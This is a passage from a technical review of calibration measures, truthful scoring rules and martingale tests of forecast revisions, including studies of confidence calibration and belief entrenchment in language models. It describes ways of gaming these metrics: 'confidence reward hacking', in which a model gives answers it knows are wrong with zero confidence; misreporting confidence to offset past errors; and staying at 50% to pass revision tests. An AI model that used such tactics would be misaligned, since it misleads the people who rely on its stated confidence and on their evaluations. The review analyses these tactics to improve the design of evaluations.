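The conflict largely disappears if small random disturbances keep the true probabilities from falling exactly on such thresholds. For that case, Qiao and Zhao propose a measure that takes a random half of the forecasts, adds up the errors of those below a cutoff, and uses the cutoff that gives the largest total.

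### Judging all the forecasts at once

An evaluator can get exact truthfulness by collecting every forecast before the forecaster learns any outcome. For this case, Hartline and colleagues propose the *averaged two-bin calibration error*, which splits the forecasts into those below a boundary and those at or above it. The evaluator adds up the errors on each side, squares the two totals, adds the squares and divides by T², then averages the result over all boundaries from 0 to 1.

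To see why honesty is best, take any group of independent events with true probabilities p and reports r. The expected squared total is

E[(Σ(r − y))²] = (Σ(r − p))² + Σp(1 − p).

Honest reports make the first term zero. The second term depends only on the events. Each event falls on exactly one side of the boundary, so the second terms add up to the same total wherever the boundary lies. Ordinary grouped measures divide by the size of each group, so a forecaster can shrink the second term by putting more events into one large group.

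The timing of the forecasts is essential. For the 100 flips and ten impossible events, the two-bin error before division by T² is:

| When the forecaster chooses the last ten forecasts | 0% (honest) | 50% (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flips (expected error) | 25 | 50 |
| After seeing 55 heads | 25 | 0 |

Before the flips, the number of heads has a variance of 25, and the false forecasts add a bias of 5, which contributes another 25 when squared. After the flips, the forecaster knows the size and direction of the excess and can choose a bias that cancels it. The measure used in both rows therefore rewards honest forecasts before the flips and false forecasts after them.

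### Why no sequential measure is exactly truthful

A better formula can't fully solve this timing problem. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, August 2026) proves that no measure for a sequence of yes-or-no events can be complete, sound and exactly truthful, even if the events are independent. A measure is *complete* if the expected error it assigns to calibrated forecasts shrinks to zero as the record grows, and *sound* if the expected error it assigns to miscalibrated forecasts stays above some positive amount. A measure needs both properties to reliably separate calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones.

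The simplest version of the argument assumes that the order of the forecasts doesn't matter. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether each of ten fair coins will land heads, then predicts ten events that are certain to happen. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten coins land tails. If they do, an honest forecaster has said 50% ten times for events that never happened, which looks like bad calibration. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% for the ten certain events has said 50% 20 times, and ten of those events happened, which looks perfect. With a long enough record, a complete and sound measure must give the second record a lower error. A forecaster who lies only after this rare run of tails therefore does better on average than one who is always honest.

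For measures that do depend on order, Gokul and colleagues change a record one event at a time. They start with forecasts of 50% for fair coins, which are calibrated. Working forward from the first event, they replace 50% with 100% wherever the event happened. By the end, every remaining forecast of 50% belongs to an event that didn't happen, so the record is miscalibrated and has a higher expected error than at the start. At least one replacement must have raised the error. They then construct a series of independent events in which the forecaster can reach the point of that replacement, knowing that the next event is certain. The true forecast is 100%, but the forecaster expects a lower error from saying 50%.

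The incentive to lie can be extremely small, though, because it may exist only after a very rare history. The proof guarantees a gain of at least 2^(2−T)/T times the difference in expected error between the miscalibrated and calibrated records. For 110 forecasts, this lower bound is about 3 × 10⁻³⁵ times the difference.

Gokul and colleagues also show how to make a calibration measure very nearly truthful. They take an existing measure, such as smooth calibration error divided by T, and subtract a threshold that covers ordinary bad luck, treating any negative result as zero. Then they add a small multiple of the average squared error. In the coin example, a threshold of 0.1 turns the honest forecaster's error of 0.045 into 0, so the forecaster has no past error worth offsetting with later forecasts. If the squared error has a weight of 0.1, the honest forecaster's final error is 0.0227 and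 the liar's is 0.0250.

The threshold also allows real miscalibration of up to 0.1. In the construction, both the threshold and the weight on squared error shrink towards zero as the record grows, so the measure remains complete and sound. A threshold that shrinks more slowly gives a stronger guarantee of truthfulness but allows more miscalibration in the meantime.

### Passing without knowing anything

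A forecaster can also exploit past errors without knowing anything about the events. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) showed that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be as well calibrated as desired in the long run, whatever sequence of events occurs. The randomness is necessary because any forecaster with a fixed rule would be badly calibrated if rain fell exactly when the forecast was below 50%.

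Foster and Hart give a simple method. The forecaster tracks the excess for each possible forecast, say 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. If any forecast has an excess of zero, the forecaster uses that forecast. Otherwise, some forecast with a positive excess must be immediately below one with a negative excess, because the excess can't be negative at 0% or positive at 100%. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their excesses.

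Suppose the excess is 3 at 40% and −1 at 50%. The forecaster says 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. The average of D(y − c), the product of old and new errors, is

- 0.25 × 3 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.075 if it rains;
- −0.25 × 3 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.075 if it stays dry.

This average is the same whether or not it rains, and a finer scale of forecasts makes it smaller. If the forecaster had simply said 40%, rain would have made the product 1.8. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because it manages the past record and predicts nothing. They propose checking whether well-calibrated human forecasters' new errors tend to offset their old ones, though they don't suggest that these forecasters do this consciously.

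The ignorant forecaster has no belief about tomorrow's rain to misreport, whereas the forecaster in the coin example knows that ten events won't happen and conceals it. A truthful measure would remove the coin forecaster's reason to lie, but it wouldn't necessarily expose the ignorant one. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a forecaster without any knowledge can keep total SSCE to around √T on any sequence. They consider this an advantage, because they think a useful measure should be one that forecasters can do well on in every task.

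More elaborate tests have the same weakness. Foster and Vohra's (2011) review *Calibration* describes a theorem by Sandroni about tests that end after a finite number of events. If such a test nearly always passes forecasters who know the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it just as reliably. The proof treats forecasting as a game against nature. If nature announced the probabilities it was using, the forecaster could repeat them and pass. The minimax theorem then implies that some randomised strategy passes without the announcement. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows a countably infinite list of calibration tests can pass them all at once.

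Evaluators have some ways around these results. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) test several experts together, checking whether each is calibrated given what the others predicted. A true expert always passes, and false experts fail in all but a topologically small set of cases. Fortnow and Vohra give another test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers.

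Forecasters are easier to compare by proper scores than by calibration. In one of Foster and Vohra's examples, dry and rainy days alternate. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated in the long run, with an average squared error of 0.25. One who says 0% on dry days and 100% on rainy days is also perfectly calibrated, with an error of 0. One who says 10% on dry days and 90% on rainy days is slightly miscalibrated, but has an error of only 0.01. Squared error is a proper score, and it ranks this useful forecaster far above the one who always says 50%.

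### Language models

Researchers who train language models to state their confidence usually reward each answer separately and use ECE only to measure the result. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a widely used reward of this kind. In the notation of *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), it is

R = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The squared error is a proper score, so the model does best by stating its true probability p of being right. That earns p² on average, so the model also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right. No debt can build up, because the confidence stated for one answer has no effect on the reward for another. In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while this reward improved it.

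The proper score must be combined with a reward for correctness, because a model chooses its answers as well as its confidence. If the reward is only the negative squared error, a model that is 60% sure of an answer has an expected reward of −0.24, but it can get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and show that it can occur on practical datasets. They prove that adding a fixed reward of 1 for a right answer removes the incentive only if the weight on the squared error is no more than 1. At a weight of 2, a deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right.

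More recent work keeps this division between training and measurement. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) builds on the squared error of each answer. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards agreement among right answers to the same question and disagreement among wrong ones, and reports that ECE fell by up to 57%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also reports ECE, but warns that it may fall during training simply because accuracy improves.

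Tan and colleagues describe two rewards that are not proper scores. One compares confidence with a smoothed measure of accuracy, and the other is based on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Neither is a calibration error over a series of forecasts. These papers contain no example of a model trained on such an error, though developers may have trained one without publishing the results.

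Any distortion would depend on what the model could remember. A forecasting agent that keeps a log of its past forecasts and their outcomes would have the information it needs to offset old errors with new forecasts. In ordinary training, a model answers each question without knowing how its earlier answers turned out, so it can't offset particular errors. It could still score well without distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. A model that gets 60% of questions right could state 60% confidence on every one and have an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero. A developer who chose among versions of a model by ECE alone might select this behaviour even if training had never rewarded it.

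Adding a proper score to a series-level penalty weakens this incentive but may not remove it. Suppose an agent tries to minimise its total squared error plus w times the total size of its excesses, and its 50% group has a large positive excess. Reporting 50% for an event with a true probability p below 0.5 adds (0.5 − p)² to the expected squared error and reduces the expected excess in that group by 0.5 − p. If we ignore the other groups, this misreport lowers the expected total whenever 0.5 − p is less than w. With w = 0.1, the agent would forecast the ten impossible events honestly, but it would report a 45% chance as 50% until the excess was nearly gone.

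## Testing reports for predictable revisions

Calibration compares each forecast with an outcome, so it can miss faults in how forecasts change over time. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5 and gets two independent readings, each right 75% of the time, but bases every report on the latest reading alone. It then reports only 0.75 or 0.25, and events it calls 75% likely happen 75% of the time. Yet after it reports 0.75, its next report averages only 0.56. Anyone who knows this habit can predict the direction of the average revision.

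### Why honest revisions are unpredictable

On Monday, the forecaster in the bill example thinks the committee is equally likely to approve or reject the bill, which would move its belief to 0.9 or 0.1. Its belief today has to be the average of the two:

p₁ = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The probability a forecaster expects to report later, on average, should equal the one she reports now, whatever kind of news may arrive. This is the martingale property, E[p₂] = p₁. A forecaster who expects on Monday to be more confident by Friday, on average, already has a reason to be more confident on Monday.

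The property also holds after any history of reports. If f is any number that an evaluator can calculate from the reports so far, then

E[f × (p₂ − p₁)] = 0.

Each choice of f gives a different test. The evaluator multiplies f by the next revision, averages the product over many questions and checks whether the average is close to zero.

The test assumes that the forecaster's starting beliefs are roughly right. Someone who sincerely thinks that committees approve half of all bills, when they approve only a fifth, will keep lowering their forecasts without lying or reasoning badly. Predictable revisions therefore show that something is wrong with the reports, the reasoning or the starting beliefs, but they don't show which.

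### Revisions in the same direction

In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) used earlier revisions as f and called forecasts weakly efficient if past revisions are uncorrelated with later revisions and errors. He tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of 51 tests. A forecast that had just gone up tended to go up again. The results are very lopsided, though the tests may not be independent, since one shock can move many forecasts together.

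In his 1985 working paper, Nordhaus followed successive forecasts of the same event, which he argued can make the test more powerful. Most earlier studies had compared forecasts of different events.

Shading produces this pattern. A forecaster that puts a weight of λ on stability leaves its report short of its belief by λ times the revision it has just made, so the outcome tends to lie further in the same direction. If the forecasts have no other flaw, regressing the final error on the last revision estimates λ.

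### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived another test from the martingale property. They measure the movement of a belief by its squared change, and its uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a belief of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. Subtracting the fall in uncertainty from the movement gives

(p₂ − p₁)² − [p₁(1 − p₁) − p₂(1 − p₂)] = (2p₁ − 1)(p₁ − p₂).

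The right-hand side is a number known on Monday times the negative of the revision, so it averages zero for an honest Bayesian. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the evaluator counts the outcome as a last report of 0 or 1, the final uncertainty is zero, and total movement equals the starting uncertainty on average.

The table applies this to the bill, with two more forecasters who hold the same beliefs:

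| Forecaster | Reports | Movement, Monday to Friday | Movement, Friday to outcome | Total | Starting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shading | 0.5, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Exaggerating | 0.5, then 1 or 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Low-start | 0, then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Steady | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

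The shading forecaster moves too little, and the exaggerating and low-start forecasters move too much. But the shortfall from shading appears only once the outcome is known. Between Monday and Friday, the shaded report moves by 0.04 and its uncertainty also falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. The test can't detect errors in a revision that starts at 0.5, because 2p₁ − 1 is then zero.

In the 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. The shading forecaster reaches that total after about 18 bills. By then the average shortfall of 0.08 would be nearly three times its standard error, so the test would probably detect it.

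Shading this heavy is easy to find, but milder errors take more data to detect. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a forecaster underreacted slightly to each of a long series of signals. With 100 such series, the movement test detected the error 63% of the time, compared with 14% for a test of whether each revision predicts the next. They don't claim that the movement test is always better, and a correlation between revisions may more easily reveal a forecaster who overreacts to news and corrects the mistake in the next report.

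A single smooth series proves very little. Suppose a politician will win unless they make a gaffe in the next 100 days, and the chance of getting through without one is 50%. If no gaffe occurs, an honest forecast rises from 0.5 to 1 in 100 small steps, and the squared changes sum to less than 0.003. In the other half of cases, a gaffe causes a large movement by sending the forecast to zero. An evaluator who saw only the winning campaign might accuse the forecaster of holding back.

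The movement test also depends on probabilities having a fixed scale from 0 to 1. For a forecast of inflation or a storm's position, the evaluator would also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without that information, any series of forecasts could be likely for an honest Bayesian.

The test often finds too much movement in real forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin examined 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 people who forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and people whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second. Random errors in the reports also add movement, but Augenblick and Rabin consider it implausible that they were large enough to explain the result, which would require a standard deviation of about 0.13 at a belief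 of 0.5. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) found a far larger excess in a national survey of American wage expectations, where movement was 518% of the fall in uncertainty.

### Passing by staying silent

The steady forecaster in the table ignored the committee's decision but still passes the test, because its reports match those of an honest forecaster who received no news. Augenblick and Rabin note that ignoring a signal doesn't violate their equation, and they consider this partly an advantage, since a reasonable person can miss news. This tolerance becomes a problem when an evaluator rewards forecasters for passing.

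Suppose the evaluator scores each question by how far movement differs from the fall in uncertainty. For the honest forecaster, who reports 0.9 or 0.1 on Friday, the difference is −0.08 nine times in ten and +0.72 one time in ten. These differences average zero, but the steady forecaster still scores better because its difference is zero on every question. Training on this criterion would teach an agent to report 0.5 until it knew the outcome.

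A forecast that stays at 50% until the outcome has no revisions to predict, and if half of all bills pass, its errors are unpredictable too. More tests for predictability therefore wouldn't help. The evaluator also has to score accuracy, because the honest forecaster is much more accurate than the steady one.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the martingale property to the written reasoning of language models. A second model acts as judge, reading the reasoning and giving a probability for the answer after each step. The score is the slope β₁ in the regression

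change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × belief before the change.

For an honest and well-informed reasoner, the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that the higher a belief already is, the more it tends to rise. He, Shirado and colleagues call this *belief entrenchment*. Their measure detects a model whose reasoning moves its estimate further in the direction it already leaned, but not a model that never changes its estimate, which would also have a slope of zero.

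The tests covered six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4. The models forecast events, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. They were given no special instructions, told to think critically, or told to argue only for what they already believed.

When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions. These slopes apply to each step of reasoning, so their effects can add up. If a belief of 0.5 did not change, a slope of 0.037 would raise a belief of 0.8 to about 0.811 after one step and about 0.93 after ten.

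Asking models to think critically made little difference. Across all tasks, the average slope was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction and 0.082 when models had to argue for their existing belief. Oddly, the three negative slopes all came from paper reviews under this last instruction, which should have produced the strongest entrenchment.

He, Shirado and colleagues also had two copies of a model debate each other, and concluded that debate reduces entrenchment overall. In forecasting, no slope under debate differed significantly from zero. But in paper reviews, 13 of the 18 slopes were higher under debate than under ordinary reasoning.

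In forecasting, slopes further from zero were associated with larger squared errors (Brier scores). For step-by-step reasoning, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score just below 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 corresponded to a score above 0.25. A model that always answered 0.5 would have a slope of zero and a Brier score of exactly 0.25, so it would do better than the more entrenched forecasters on both measures.

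The link to accuracy held when He, Shirado and colleagues controlled for factors such as the model and its instructions. The link is still only a correlation, and they could not show it for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy. A positive slope can also come from a cautious first estimate. If a model first assigns a probability of 0.6 to events that happen 80% of the time and then moves to 0.8 after reasoning, its revisions are predictable but its later estimates are better.

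Relying on a judge is a more serious weakness. The judge, normally GPT-4o, is told to give its own belief as an independent observer, so the score partly measures how GPT-4o responds to an argument. The judge also receives all the steps together. It is told to use only the steps up to each point, but any influence from later steps would create false entrenchment. Suppose an honest forecaster starts at 0.5 on the bill in two cases, and the judge puts that first belief at 0.54 when the reasoning ends at 0.9 and at 0.46 when it ends at 0.1. The judge's estimate of the first belief then predicts the revision, although the forecaster's actual starting belief was the same both times.

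Random errors by the judge can't explain the positive slopes, because a first estimate that is too high by chance will tend to come down, which pushes the slope below zero. He, Shirado and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's estimates with those of other judges. The correlations were about 0.75 to 0.78 with three other models, and 0.88 and 0.72 with two people who each rated about 20 problems. The agreement is reasonable, but these comparisons wouldn't reveal an error that all the judges shared.

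### Training beliefs to settle

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions, which let them read each option's probability directly from the model instead of relying on a judge. They had the model answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible. Those answers contain no new evidence about the question, so the probabilities should not drift. In their first example, the probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled.

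Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways. One was to ask the question several times separately and put those "seed" answers in the prompt before the series began. The other was to train the model so that its early probabilities matched its own later ones. The table gives the expected calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of questions, where lower is better:

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CSQA |
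|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Five seed answers | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.197 |
| Training and one seed answer | 0.123 | 0.194 | 0.114 |
| Training and five seed answers | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

Training with five seeds improved calibration on all three sets and kept accuracy within about one percentage point of the accuracy from asking once. The other methods helped on some sets and hurt on others. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for sound Bayesian beliefs but doesn't guarantee good calibration, and they warn that their method stabilises false beliefs as well as true ones.

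The target comes from the model itself, as it does in training on majority votes. A model that gave the same answer to every question would have no drift, and this shortcut led to collapse under agreement rewards. We need the accuracy figures to check for it, and they show no sign of it here.

### Slow, biased or strategic

Suppose three forecasters all move from 0.5 to 0.7 when the evidence justifies 0.9. The first believes 0.9 but reports 0.7 to look consistent. The second has read only half the news. The third has read all of it but underestimates how much the committee's decision matters. Their reports are identical, so no test of the reports alone can tell the three forecasters apart.

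This problem goes back to the earliest work on revisions. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 revisions by four major forecasters and their consensus. They concluded that the forecasters processed news slowly, and that the pattern also fit a dislike of large, rapid changes. One forecaster told Nordhaus that he smoothed his forecasts for his customers, which shows that the strategic motive exists but not how much of the pattern it explains.

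Ordinary errors of judgement can make forecasts move too little at some times and too much at others. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster with this bias would move too little after a decisive committee vote and too much after a week of minor rumours. Over a long record, the two errors could cancel out and the forecaster could pass the test.

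Even a program with no reputation to protect can fail this test. Augenblick and Rabin tested an algorithm from the website Fangraphs that estimates each baseball team's chance of winning as a game goes on. Over 11,753 games, its estimates moved about 7% less than they should have, given how much uncertainty fell. If a human forecaster had produced this record, an evaluator might have suspected shading.

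The same caution applies to language models. He, Shirado and colleagues had no evidence that developers had rewarded the six models they studied for constancy, so the slopes aren't evidence that the models were responding to such a reward. The models could have learned the pattern from human writing, which often argues towards a conclusion the author already holds.

Other experiments show that models do tend to stick with their own answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. The models then received advice, presented as coming from another model with a stated accuracy, and answered again. Half the time they could see their first answer, and otherwise the researchers had replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, changed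 its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the first one and 32.5% when it could not.

In an easier task, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one, and the model switched away from it 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying the visible answer. When they instead told the model that the visible answer came from a different model, seeing the answer no longer made it more likely to keep it. It changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The opposite pattern would be justified, because another model's answer could contain new information, while the model's own answer contains none.

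Yet the same model gave too much weight to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice had almost exactly the right effect. For example, if a model is 75% sure and an adviser with 60% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 67%. A change 2.58 times as large would take it to about 54%. These two errors could cancel out in a single measure of how far the model moves.

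Kumaran and colleagues interpret the attachment as a drive for self-consistency and suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential to criticism. Their experiment is strong evidence that ownership of an answer matters. It can't show that a reward for consistency produced the attachment, because they changed what the model could see and kept its training the same.

Research on professional forecasters has come closer to separating incentives from beliefs. Gemmi and Valchev found no bias in the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for internal use. The Federal Reserve publishes these only after five years, so its staff have little reason to compete for attention. Private forecasters answer the survey anonymously, but they give the same figures in public, where they do compete.

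Private and central-bank forecasters also differ in their data, resources and training, any of which could contribute to the gap. Wanting to stand out is also a different incentive from being rewarded for constancy.

### Changing only the criterion

An experiment could settle whether the payment rule causes predictable revisions by randomly assigning forecasters to two groups that get the same questions and news and differ only in how they are paid. One group would earn a quadratic score for each report, and the other would earn the same score minus a penalty based on the square of each revision.

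Suppose people underreact slightly, so that those paid only for accuracy move from 0.5 to 0.8 when the evidence justifies 0.9. Those who are also penalized for revising, with λ = 1, will move only to 0.65 if they respond fully to the penalty. The bias reduces the revision from 0.4 to 0.3 in both groups, and the penalty halves it to 0.15 in the second. If both groups moved to 0.8, slow or biased thinking would explain the entire shortfall. Falk and Zimmermann's letter-counting experiment had a very similar design, and their participants' estimates became far more consistent when consistency could win them a job.

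A developer could train copies of one language model on the same questions, adding the penalty for only half the copies. Unlike Van Belle and colleagues' forecasting networks, a language model has access to its Monday report, so it could learn either to react less to the news or to take in the news but still stay close to that report.

Kumaran and colleagues' method of hiding the first answer offers a way to tell these apart. After training, the developer would ask for Friday's forecast twice, once in the original conversation and once in a new one that contains all the evidence but no earlier report. If the evidence justifies 0.9, the possible results include these:

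| Forecast in the original conversation | Forecast in a new conversation | Likely effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | The model learned to stay close to its earlier report |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | The model learned to react less to the news |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | The model's forecasts did not change |

The comparison needs the copies trained without the penalty because models can stick to an earlier answer they can see even when revising it carries no penalty, so only the difference between the two sets of copies would measure the criterion's effect. The developer could then tell both sets that revisions no longer carry a penalty and ask again, to find out whether the penalised copies shade their reports out of habit or only when doing so improves their score.
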